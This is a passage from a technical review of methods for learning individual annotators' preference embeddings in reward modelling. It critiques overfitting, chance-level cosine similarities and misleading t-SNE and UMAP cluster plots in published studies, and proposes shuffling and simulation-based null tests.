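|---|---|---|
| 4 | PRISM, average in the training data of Bose and colleagues | 100% |
| 16 | Twice the number of weights | 50% |
| 19 | PRISM, average after conversion to pairs | 24% |
| 67 | Community Alignment, median | Less than one in a billion |
| About 2,000 | Reddit TL;DR, average for the 40 annotators in both splits | Effectively 0 |

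On PRISM, a model can fit an annotator's training labels very well without having learned anything about that person, just as it could fit past coin tosses perfectly without being able to predict the next one. Dong and colleagues also consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators effectively.

Even an imperfect fit can mislead. By a standard approximation for linear models, eight weights fitted to 67 coin tosses would match about 64% of them, and eight weights fitted to 2,000 would match 52% or 53%. Accuracy on new tosses would be 50% in both cases.

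Overfitting gets worse with more weights per annotator. With 16, as in Shashidhar and colleagues' later run, an embedding has an even chance of fitting 32 random labels perfectly. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which reduces the number of label patterns an embedding can fit, but learning $V$ from the same labels adds flexibility. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 PRISM participants with an average of 3.84 examples each, or about 2,470 in total. Since the text representation has 4,096 numbers, even a single direction shared by everyone could in principle fit that many random labels.

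Once an embedding fits all of a person's labels, its length stops being informative. Doubling every weight makes the model more confident in labels it already predicts correctly, which lowers the loss further. Without a penalty or other limit, the embedding keeps growing as long as training continues. Poddar and colleagues note the related problem that rewards learned from comparisons can differ widely in scale between annotators.

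### Workload and penalty strength

When an annotator gives few labels, training has little opportunity to move their embedding away from its random starting point. By default, PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws each number in an embedding from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so an embedding of eight numbers has a typical length of about 2.7. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.001, one pass through 20 labels would usually move it by less than 0.1, so its position would depend almost entirely on the random draw.

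Longer training with a penalty removes most traces of the random start, but the learned embedding still depends on how many labels the annotator gave. Suppose the penalty applies to an annotator's deviation from average taste, and the shared direction rates the two responses in each pair about equally. Suppose also that the differences in basis rewards are independent with variance 1. The penalty then acts roughly like $4\lambda$ extra labels in favour of average taste. After $n$ labels, the embedding keeps a share $n/(n+4\lambda)$ of any real difference, plus some noise. The next table shows the typical distance from the centre for eight weights and $\lambda=5$.

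| Labels given | Annotator with exactly average taste | Annotator whose true distance from average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 67 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An annotator with average taste and one with distinctive taste are about equally far from the centre when each has given four labels. An annotator with average taste who gave 20 labels appears more unusual than one with distinctive taste who gave four. Among annotators with average taste, one who gave 20 labels is about five times as far from the centre as one who gave 2,000.

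A stronger penalty reduces the noise but also shrinks real differences. If $\lambda$ were 50, the estimate for an annotator with 67 labels would keep only a quarter of a true difference.

The pattern also depends on how the loss weights each person. In the table, every label counts equally, so annotators with more labels also have more influence on $V$. LoRe averages the loss within each annotator first, which gives everyone equal influence, so a single label from someone who gave four counts 500 times as much as one from someone who gave 2,000. If a developer combined this averaging with an equal penalty for everyone, all embeddings would shrink by the same proportion. Annotators with the fewest labels would then tend to be furthest from the centre, because their embeddings would contain the most noise.

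In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) saw an effect of workload in a real dataset, though not with learned embeddings. They represented each of 20 hate-speech annotators by their labelling history, with 1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for texts the person hadn't labelled. In a two-dimensional plot, the three annotators who had labelled almost 35% of the texts were far apart, and the other 17 were close together.

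Each text had only one annotator, so no two people had non-zero entries in the same place. The squared distance between any two people's histories is therefore the total number of texts they labelled, regardless of which labels they gave.

Yin and colleagues state that embeddings learned during training don't depend on how much each annotator labelled, but they left learned embeddings out of the analysis that revealed the problem. The calculation above also gives reason to doubt their claim. Adding learned embeddings lowered the model's macro F1, an average of its scores on the two classes, from 76 to 65 on that dataset. Overfitting could explain the drop, but they didn't test for it.

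Even with unlimited labels, the length of an annotator's embedding would partly reflect how carefully they label, because a careful annotator has a longer embedding than a careless one with the same taste.

### Annotators who saw different prompts

The direction of an embedding depends on which pairs the annotator judged. In step 4, each label moves the embedding only along $g$, the difference between the two responses. If the responses differ only in how detailed they are, the label can't change the embedding's weight on formality.

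Suppose Ana and Ben both like detail and formality equally, so each has true preference weights of (1, 1). Ana judges news summaries that differ only in detail, and Ben judges emails that differ only in formality. With plenty of labels and a penalty that shrinks unused weights to zero, her embedding approaches (1, 0) and his approaches (0, 1). These embeddings are at right angles even though Ana and Ben have the same preferences. Without the penalty, each unused weight would stay at its random starting value.

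More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Ana would have to judge pairs that differ in formality, and Ben pairs that differ in detail. Giving all annotators some of the same pairs would help, but PRISM has almost no shared pairs because people wrote their own prompts.

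## Cosine similarity between annotators, measured against chance

The cosine similarity of two annotator embeddings, $a$ and $b$, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

In the training example above, Dev's embedding moved to (0.2, −0.15) after one label. An annotator whose embedding is (0.4, −0.3) has a cosine similarity of 1 with Dev, even though that embedding is twice as long as his.

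Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, which is useful because length partly reflects how carefully a person labels and how many labels they gave. But the direction of a very short embedding may be little more than noise, and cosine similarity treats it as equally reliable.

### Cosines and groups in the TL;DR study

Shashidhar and colleagues describe an algorithm from Park and colleagues that assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's labels, but in their own experiment they formed the groups from the embeddings. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B for five passes through the labels in three settings, drew a heat map of the cosine similarities for each, and listed the pairs of annotators that stood out.

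| Annotators | Numbers per embedding | Cosines listed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.75, −0.71, −0.73, −0.77, −0.88 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.45, 0.41, −0.38 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.61, −0.73 |

They concluded from the heat maps and t-SNE plots that annotators could be grouped by similarity. They trained the reward models for their two groups on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of test labels correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on all annotators.

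Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and labellers on this dataset agreed with each other 72% of the time, so all three models had learned very little even of what the annotators have in common. They are unlikely to have learned much about how the annotators differ.

The gain from grouping is between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. With 10,000 test labels, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, before counting variation between training runs. The comparison also needs the single model's accuracy on each group, because one group's labels may be easier to predict.

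Shashidhar and colleagues didn't test random splits of the annotators. They could have drawn 100 random splits with the same group sizes and trained two models for each. If many of those splits had also reached 53%, the improvement would not be evidence that the embeddings had found people with similar tastes.

### How large cosines get by chance

Embeddings that contain no information still have non-zero cosines. *ABID* (2020) shows that the cosine between two random directions has an average of 0 and a variance of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.35 with eight coordinates and 0.25 with 16. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that with 768 coordinates, over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be very unlikely by chance with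 768 coordinates, but it is less than one standard deviation from zero with eight.

The exact probability comes from a short derivation in *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014). To get a random direction, draw $d$ numbers $G_1,\dots,G_d$ from a standard bell curve and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. Then rotate the axes so that the other embedding lies along the first one. The cosine is now $c=G_1/\sqrt{G_1^2+\dots+G_d^2}$, and it follows that

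$$t=\frac{c\,\sqrt{d-1}}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

has Student's t distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom.

The smallest cosine on the list for eight numbers is 0.71 in absolute value, which gives $t=2.67$. A random pair has a 3.2% chance of reaching a value at least this large in either direction. Since 21 annotators form 210 pairs, about 6.7 pairs should reach it by chance, and Shashidhar and colleagues list seven. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The expected counts are this report's own calculations from the paper's published cosines.

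| Run | Cosine at least this far from 0 | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 annotators, 8 numbers | 0.71 | 6.7 | 7 |
| | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2 |
| | 0.88 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40 annotators, 16 numbers | 0.61 | 7.3 | 4 |
| | 0.68 | 2.1 | 2 |
| | 0.73 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 21 annotators, 16 numbers | 0.45 | 14.7 | 1 |

Even the most extreme values could easily arise by chance. With 21 annotators and eight numbers per annotator, random directions would produce at least one cosine as far from zero as −0.88 in about 31% of runs. With 40 annotators and 16 numbers per annotator, they would produce at least one as far from zero as −0.73 in about half of runs.

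The cosine of 0.80 between annotators 8 and 9 is less impressive than it looks, because Shashidhar and colleagues picked out that pair after looking at all 210. For a pair chosen in advance, the probability of a cosine that far from zero by chance would be 1%, so chance alone should produce about two among 210 pairs.

The run with 21 annotators and 16-number embeddings is odd in the opposite direction. Random embeddings should have given about 15 pairs at 0.45 or beyond, but 0.45 is the largest value on the list. Either the list omits larger cosines, or the angles between these embeddings were closer to right angles than they would be for random ones. This run also supplied the two groups. None of the seven pairs from the eight-number run appears on its list.

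All these comparisons depend on how complete the lists are. Shashidhar and colleagues present the listed values as observations from the heat maps, so they may have left out other large values. A better test would use every cosine in the heat map, for example by checking whether the squared cosines average more than $1/d$.

A match with chance doesn't prove that the annotators are alike, either. Training may have moved the embeddings very little from their random starting points, in which case the cosines give no information about the annotators. Real differences can also produce chance-level cosines. If people's tastes varied independently on eight features, with no direction more common than another, perfectly measured embeddings would have the same distribution of cosines as random ones. The comparison tests whether annotators' tastes are more similar or more opposed than random directions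 would be, and annotators can differ without being either.

This comparison would probably detect two tight, opposite groups. Suppose the two groups have opposite tastes, and half of each embedding's squared length comes from the group's shared taste and half from noise. Annotators in the same group would then have cosines around 0.5, and annotators in different groups around −0.5. With 21 annotators and eight numbers per embedding, dozens of pairs would have cosines above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the published list is close to complete, it is evidence against such groups.

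The calculation also assumes that uninformative embeddings have no preferred direction. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so every cosine is zero or above. Two annotators with eight random non-negative weights each would have an average cosine of nearly 0.6, so using zero as the baseline would make everyone look similar.

### The same predictions with different cosines

The cosine between two annotators' embeddings may not measure their similarity, even when chance can't explain it. In models that calculate rewards as $e(x,y)^\top V w_u$, many different sets of embeddings give exactly the same predictions but can have different cosines.

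Suppose the two basis rewards measure detail and formality. Dev cares only about detail, so his embedding is (1, 0), and Chloe cares only about formality, so hers is (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. If the second basis reward is replaced with formality minus detail, Dev's embedding is still (1, 0), but Chloe's becomes (1, 1), because detail plus (formality minus detail) equals formality. The model gives every response the same reward as before, but the cosine is now 0.71.

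More extreme choices of the second basis reward can give almost any cosine. If this reward is formality minus ten times detail, Chloe's embedding is (10, 1) and the cosine is 0.995. If it is formality plus ten times detail, her embedding is (−10, 1) and the cosine is −0.995.

Replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, changes the basis but leaves every product $Vw_u$ the same. If each embedding has eight numbers, then for any eight annotators, some change of basis puts their embeddings at right angles to one another, provided none is a linear combination of the others. Eldagla and colleagues prove that a change of basis also leaves their training loss unchanged, since their penalty applies to the products of $V$ and the weights. They therefore report only the directions $Vw_u$, which don't depend on the basis.

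The penalty used in training determines whether the cosines are unique. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that multiply user embeddings by item embeddings to predict what people will choose. If the penalty applies to the product, the modeller can stretch any coordinate of the user embeddings and shrink the same coordinate of the item embeddings to match, which can change the cosines but leaves the predictions and the penalty the same. If the penalty applies to the two sets of embeddings separately, only rotations leave both the same, and rotations don't change cosines.

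Steck and colleagues show that in the first case, when a model has as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained embeddings of 50 numbers on the simulated choices. Three reasonable rescalings of the same model gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

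Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those values are the best measure of similarity. The penalty still determines how much weight each coordinate gets. Without a penalty, the random start and the length of training determine these weights.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the algebra is correct, but that the training method is to blame rather than the cosine. He argues that the freedom to stretch coordinates disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1, since stretching a coordinate would change some of the lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected their directions.

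The second point is right, but Bouhsine's proof of the first leaves out the case where stretching one coordinate and shrinking another keeps the embeddings' lengths the same. For example, the embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5.

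With more annotators, that coincidence becomes unlikely for simple stretching, but general changes of basis are harder to rule out. For embeddings of eight numbers, a change of basis has 36 adjustable quantities that affect lengths and angles, and fixing each annotator's length removes at most one. So 21 annotators leave at least 15 free, and removing them all would take at least 36 annotators. For embeddings of 16 numbers, it would take at least 136. Fixing the lengths therefore wouldn't make the cosines unique in a model of this kind with as few annotators as the TL;DR study had. It would also prevent the embeddings from representing an annotator who is close to average or one who answers carelessly.

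### Removing what everyone shares

Annotators share many preferences, such as favoring accurate summaries over invented ones. If their embeddings include these shared preferences, their cosine similarity will be high even when their other preferences are opposed.

In the earlier notation, each embedding is $G+b_u$, the average plus the annotator's deviation. Suppose $G$ has length 3 and every deviation has length 1 and is at right angles to $G$. Two annotators have a cosine of 1 if their deviations are identical, 0.9 if they are unrelated, and 0.8 if they are opposite. A heat map of these cosines would make the annotators look nearly unanimous. Subtracting $G$ from each embedding changes the three cosines to 1, 0 and −1.

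Eldagla and colleagues found that the reward directions they fitted for individuals were close to the shared direction. When they repeated the fit on different training splits, the average cosine between fits was 0.8649 for both the shared and the individual directions. The shared part of the individual directions is enough to explain their figure, so it does not show that personal tastes are stable.

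The TL;DR study's eight-number embeddings don't appear to have this problem, because several of the listed cosines are strongly negative. In that design, the language model can represent the shared preferences, so the embeddings can point in any direction.

If the model has no separate shared term, the simplest correction is to subtract the average embedding, which moves the centre towards the largest group. If 80% of annotators are at 1 on a scale and 20% are at −1, the average is 0.6, so the majority end up 0.4 from the new centre and the minority 1.6. The same amount of noise would then change the majority's directions much more, so members of the majority might look less alike than members of the minority.

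Subtraction also exposes how noisy the individual terms are. If noise makes up half of each deviation's squared length, two people with identical tastes will have a cosine of about 0.5. But for a single pair with eight numbers each, the cosine must exceed about 0.67 to fall outside the range that covers 95% of random pairs.

Removing shared content also helped in an experiment on written explanations. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of four annotators had labelled a pair of sentences and explained the choice. A classifier using embeddings of the sentences, label and explanation together was right 41.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy was 56.5% with embeddings of only the label and explanation, after removing the component that pointed in the same direction as the sentences' embedding.

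### Comparing predictions and choices

Steck and colleagues suggest going back from the embeddings to the predictions and measuring similarity there. For annotators, this means choosing a common set of response pairs and calculating $s_{u,i}=r_u(A_i)-r_u(B_i)$, the reward difference that the model predicts for annotator $u$ on pair $i$. The similarity between annotators $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\rho_{ab}=\frac{\sum_i s_{a,i}\,s_{b,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_{a,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_{b,i}^2}}$$

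This is the correlation between the two annotators' reward differences, without the usual subtraction of averages. Without that subtraction, the result doesn't depend on which response is called A, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of both annotators' differences. A change of basis doesn't affect the result either, because it leaves every reward unchanged. Neither annotator needs to have judged the pairs, so the measure works even for PRISM.

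In the example of Dev and Chloe, suppose detail and formality have a correlation of 0.6 across the chosen pairs, because more detailed responses tend to be more formal. Then $\rho$ is 0.6 whichever basis the model uses. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model predicts that Dev and Chloe favour the same response on about 70% of pairs. Because $\rho$ depends on the pairs, comparisons between annotators have to use the same set. Calculating $\rho$ from the individual terms alone shows whether two annotators differ from the average in the same way.

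In real data, two directions with a low cosine can still produce similar scores. Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared direction with the scoring direction of the existing reward model that supplied their text representations. On PRISM the cosine was 0.01, but the scores correlated at 0.63. On Community Alignment the figures were 0.05 and 0.75. Two shared directions fitted to separate halves of the Community Alignment annotators had a cosine of 0.37 but a score correlation of 0.92. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two directions can differ greatly in ways that hardly matter for the responses people compare.

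Predicted rewards still inherit any overfitting in the embeddings, but people's actual choices on shared items provide a check. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two people chose independently at their usual rates. When the order of responses is random, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

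*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) reviews criticisms of kappa, including that it is sensitive to unbalanced labels and relies on faulty assumptions about chance. Unbalanced labels are a serious problem in hate-speech data, where most texts are harmless, but less so for preference pairs in random order. Kappa also falls when annotators are careless, so two careless people with identical tastes will have a low kappa even though their true cosine is 1.

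Yin and colleagues checked embeddings against kappa on Reddit posts that six annotators labelled for misogyny, about three per post. For each pair of annotators, they compared kappa with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine. Good embeddings should give a strong negative correlation, because people who agree more should be closer together. The correlation was −0.40 for embeddings from collaborative topic regression, a recommender method that estimates how strongly each person reacts to the topics in a text. It was −0.30 for raw labelling histories.

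The signs are right, but six annotators form only 15 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around −0.40 would run from −0.76 to 0.14. The check also omitted the embeddings the model learned during training, the kind preference researchers usually cluster. A stronger check would include them and calculate kappa from items left out of training.

### Shuffling who gave which label

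Random directions are a crude null comparison because they don't account for how many labels each person gave, which prompts they saw or how the model learns. A better null comparison keeps these features and removes only the differences between annotators.

If several people labelled each item, researchers can shuffle each item's votes among the people who labelled it. After each shuffle, they refit the embeddings and recalculate a statistic, such as the number of large cosines. They repeat this many times and count how often the statistic is at least as extreme as in the real data.

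In the table of four annotators at the start, Dev was the only one to choose B on pairs 2, 3 and 4. Shuffling gives each lone B to one of the four people at random, so the same person gets all three with probability 4 × (1/4)³, or 1 in 16. That is weak evidence that Dev is different. If he had been the only dissenter on five pairs, the probability would be 1 in 256. The unanimous pairs contribute nothing, because shuffling identical votes doesn't change them.

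Chen, Hong and colleagues used this test on two datasets in which the same four annotators labelled and explained every item. They shuffled the annotators' identities within each item 5,000 times and measured how much the annotators differed in features such as the length of their explanations and their use of modal verbs. On both datasets, the differences were substantially larger with the real identities than with the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that people have stable writing habits, but it doesn't show that they have stable preferences between responses.

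Within-item shuffling preserves each person's workload and prompts, so neither can produce a false result. Stable differences in how careful annotators are can still do so, because a careless annotator will be the lone dissenter more often than others. The method also needs shared items. It would suit the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged, but it is of little use for Reddit TL;DR or PRISM, which have too few shared pairs.

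Shuffling annotator identities across a whole dataset is always possible, but it removes too much structure. In PRISM, it would separate participants from their own prompts, so the real embeddings could look unusual compared with the shuffled ones merely because people had asked about different topics.

For groups defined in advance, such as age groups, researchers can shuffle group membership instead. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for measuring disagreement between groups of raters, does this because ordinary significance tests assume independent labels, and labels from the same person or for the same item are related. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos similarly compare real groups with random groups of matching sizes. If 80 annotators are men and 20 are women, the random groups also have 80 and 20 members, so any effect of group size is the same for the real and random groups.

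Clustering separates annotators by differences in their labels, so even random labels will produce clusters that differ on the labels used to form them. A fair test of these groups repeats the clustering after every shuffle. Random splits of matching size are sufficient only when researchers judge the groups on labels that were not used to learn the embeddings or form the clusters.

### Simulating annotators who share one reward function

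When few items have more than one annotator, researchers can create the null data themselves:

1. Fit one reward model to everyone's labels.
2. For each pair that an annotator judged, use the model to calculate the probability of choosing A, and draw a new label with that probability.
3. Train the annotator embeddings on the new labels, with the same settings as before.
4. Calculate the cosines or other statistics, and repeat with newly drawn labels.

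The simulated annotators have the same prompts and workloads as the real ones, but any differences between their embeddings come from chance, the random start or the pairs they judged. If the real embeddings are no more alike or opposed than the simulated ones, the cosines are not evidence of lasting differences. This approach works for all three datasets, but it requires repeated training, which takes a lot of computation for a language model and little for methods that use stored text representations. Eldagla and colleagues needed about three minutes on an ordinary processor to fit 200 annotators, so 100 repetitions would take about five hours.

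The result is only as reliable as the shared model. A model that is right 52% of the time, like the one in the TL;DR study, may give almost every choice a probability close to a half. Its simulated annotators would then disagree on nearly 50% of pairs, while the real labellers disagreed on 28%. Where several people judged the same pair, researchers should check that the simulated and real disagreement rates match.

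A shared model can also miss a preference that everyone has. Suppose all annotators prefer correct code, but the model can't distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Annotators who mostly judged programming answers would then have similar embeddings in the real data but not in the simulated data, even though everyone has the same taste. An unusual result therefore means that the shared model lacks something, which may or may not be differences between people.

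Eldagla and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which they reversed each label with probability one half and refitted their model. The resulting shared direction had almost zero cosine similarity with the original, and it predicted 50.6% of new labels on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. This confirms that the original direction reflects something in the labels. But random reversal removes annotators' shared preferences as well as any differences between them, so this comparison can't show whether annotators differ.

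To separate taste from care, researchers can simulate annotators who share the same taste, $r$, but follow it with different levels of care. Each simulated annotator has a level of care, $c_u$, estimated from a real annotator's labels, and prefers A to B with probability $\sigma\big(c_u\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$. If the real embeddings still stand out from the simulated ones, differences in care are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

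## What t-SNE and UMAP plots of annotators show

Eight-dimensional embeddings can't be plotted directly, and a heat map of 210 cosines is hard to read, so researchers often add a two-dimensional map on which annotators with similar embeddings should be close together. Clumps on this map may not be preference groups, because the usual mapping methods can produce clumps when there are no groups. These methods can also miss groups that exist.

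### How t-SNE draws a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. It uses the embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to find a position $y_i$ on the page for each annotator, in four steps.

1. Turn distances into neighbour probabilities. For annotator $i$, every other annotator $j$ gets a share that falls off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$:
$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$
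2. Set the widths. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each annotator. It is exactly 5 if the probability is spread evenly over five people. The software finds the $\sigma_i$ that gives each annotator this perplexity, then combines the two directions as $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.
3. Calculate similar probabilities for positions on the page, using a curve with a heavier tail:
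$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$
4. Move the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, which measures how badly the page probabilities match the original ones.

The divergence mostly penalises separating near neighbours. If two annotators have $p=0.01$ but are so far apart on the page that $q=0.0002$, their term in the sum is 0.039. If the values are swapped, so that two dissimilar annotators are close together on the page, the term's absolute value is below 0.001. A good t-SNE map therefore shows fairly reliably which annotators are near each other, but is much less reliable about everything else.

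The heavy tail of the page curve stretches large distances relative to small ones. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, an embedding distance of 0.5 with $\sigma=1$ gives a similarity of 0.88, which the page curve reaches at a distance of 0.36. An embedding distance of 3 gives 0.011, which the page curve reaches at 9.4. The ratio between the two distances therefore grows from 6 in the embedding to about 26 on the page. This stretching is deliberate, because a page has less room than eight dimensions and points would otherwise crowd together in the middle.

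The widths $\sigma_i$ adapt to each annotator, so the map also doesn't preserve the size or density of groups. Ten people with almost identical embeddings can cover about as much area as ten with loosely similar ones. Multiplying every embedding by ten doesn't change the map, because every $\sigma_i$ also grows tenfold. Annotators who barely differ can therefore produce the same map as annotators who differ a lot.

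The map can also conflict with the heat map. By default, t-SNE uses straight-line distance, so Dev's embedding of (0.2, −0.15) is 0.25 away from (0.4, −0.3), although their cosine is 1. A change of basis alters both distances and cosines, so it can change the map without changing any predictions.

### UMAP and principal component analysis

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, also tries to keep neighbours together. The user sets a number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, instead of a perplexity. UMAP links each annotator to those neighbours and gives the nearest one full weight however far away it is, so even an outlier is strongly linked to another annotator. The loss explicitly penalises placing unlinked points close together. Another setting controls how tightly points can pack, so the tightness of a clump depends partly on the user's choice.

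Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful check on t-SNE and UMAP plots. It rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which annotators vary most, the second along the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Distances along these axes are real distances in the embedding, and researchers can report what share of the variance each axis accounts for. PCA doesn't stretch the gaps between groups, but it can miss groups that differ in a direction with little variance.

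The shares of variance also need a baseline from random data. By a standard approximation, 21 random embeddings of eight numbers would put about 28% of the variance on the first axis and 20% on the second, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. Noise alone would therefore produce a two-axis plot that captures nearly half the variance.

### Maps of 21 or 40 people

Most advice about t-SNE is meant for datasets with hundreds or thousands of points. The default perplexity in the scikit-learn library is 30, which is impossible with 21 annotators because each has only 20 possible neighbours. At a perplexity of 20, all annotators would count equally as each other's neighbours, so the map could not show who is similar to whom. With 40 annotators, a perplexity of 30 is possible, but most annotators then count as neighbours of most others.

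Low settings have the opposite problem. Suppose the distances between 21 annotators were independent random draws. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbour if the distance between them is the smallest of the 39 distances that involve either one. That has a probability of 1/39, and there are 210 pairs, so there would be 5.4 such pairs on average. Anyone who goes from an annotator to that person's nearest neighbour, then to the neighbour's nearest neighbour, and so on, always ends up at one of these pairs. Linking everyone to their nearest neighbour would therefore split the 21 into five or six separate clumps, and a low perplexity can make such clumps visible. (Real embedding distances aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

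Even with more points, t-SNE can show false clusters if the perplexity is low enough. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues showed in 2016 that 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions appeared to form distinct clusters at a perplexity of 2, but spread out much more evenly at 30.

Shashidhar and colleagues plotted their 21 and 40 annotators in two and three dimensions but did not report the perplexity or the number of random starts. Without those details, the clumps in their plots are very weak evidence of groups.

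### Exaggerated and missing clusters

Small samples aren't the only cause of false clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map doesn't always reveal how strongly the data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. In one example, the map has two obvious clusters although all the original distances are nearly equal. In another, a third of the data are outliers, but the map misrepresents them and shows two well-separated clusters.

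The formula in step 1 shows how nearly equal distances can produce clusters. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the neighbour probabilities, because the constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.

If 20 annotators form two equal groups, with a distance of 1 within groups and 2 between them, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%, yet t-SNE will draw the same map from the same starting positions. In PCA, the first axis, which separates the groups, falls from 63% of the variance to 7%, while each of the other axes then holds about 5%.

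Adding exactly the same amount to every squared distance takes nearly as many dimensions as there are annotators, so it can't happen with 21 people and eight numbers each. But something close to it is likely in large embeddings, such as the 40,000 numbers per person in one of Li and colleagues' models, because independent noise in that many coordinates adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE may then reveal groups that the noise would otherwise hide, but the map doesn't show how small the difference between the groups is compared with the noise.

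Bergam and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2019 proving that t-SNE maps preserve round, well-separated clusters in the data. These theorems assume that such clusters exist, so they don't justify inferring clusters from a map.

t-SNE can fail to show the correct clusters even when real data cluster well. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples from several fields. Changing the perplexity or the heaviness of the tail didn't solve the problem. Better optimisation didn't help either, because maps with a lower loss didn't necessarily show the clusters more accurately.

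Defenders of these methods reply that many misleading maps come from poor settings, especially random starting positions. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman showed in 2021 that both t-SNE and UMAP could tangle a circle when the points started at random, but kept its shape when they started from an informative layout, such as the first two PCA axes. An informative start makes the overall arrangement of a map more trustworthy, but it doesn't answer Bergam and colleagues' objection, because the neighbour probabilities are the same wherever the points start.

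### Clusters of people who use a scale alike

Deng and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of their learned annotator embeddings and of the average of each person's label vectors. They report clusters only in the label averages, and only for one of the two datasets they plotted. In that dataset, 1,481 people rated the sentiment of texts on a five-point scale, averaging 41 texts each. In the other, 819 people marked tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 as offensive or not. The label averages for this second dataset formed a spectrum, and the plots looked similar under various settings.

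The spectrum follows from how Deng and colleagues built the embedding. With only two labels, every annotator's average must lie on the line between the two label vectors. The spectrum may reflect political beliefs, as Deng and colleagues suggest, but the share of tweets a person marked as offensive also depends on which tweets that person saw.

Five labels allow clusters to form, but a person's position still depends only on how often they used each label. Two people who used the labels in the same proportions get the same embedding, even if they disagreed about every text. The clusters therefore group people who use the scale in a similar way, and the differences between them are real but not necessarily differences of opinion. Deng and colleagues themselves found that people who often chose "somewhat negative" also tended to choose "somewhat positive", perhaps because some annotators avoid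 the ends of the scale.

After looking at the plot, they chose five clusters and ran k-means, which sorts points into however many clusters the user sets. It would return five clusters even from a single round cloud, so this step isn't independent evidence that there are five types of annotator.

The embeddings that showed no clusters still improved predictions. With BERT base, the language model behind the plots, adding the learned annotator embeddings raised accuracy on new sentiment labels from 47% to 60%. Adding the label averages raised it to 63%. The annotators in this dataset therefore differ in ways that help predict their labels, whether or not they form groups, so a plot without clusters doesn't show that annotators are alike.

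### Planted followers and contrarians

A plot is easier to judge if it includes some annotators whose behaviour is known. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) added 16 artificial annotators to each of three datasets, on offensive tweets, irony and toxicity. Eight always gave the majority's label, and the other eight always gave a different one. Each labelled an eighth of the texts.

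The AART model adds an annotator's embedding to the embedding of the text and predicts the label from the sum. Its loss includes the usual penalty on large embedding norms and a contrastive term. When two people have labelled the same text, the contrastive term pulls their embeddings together if they agreed and pushes them apart if they didn't.

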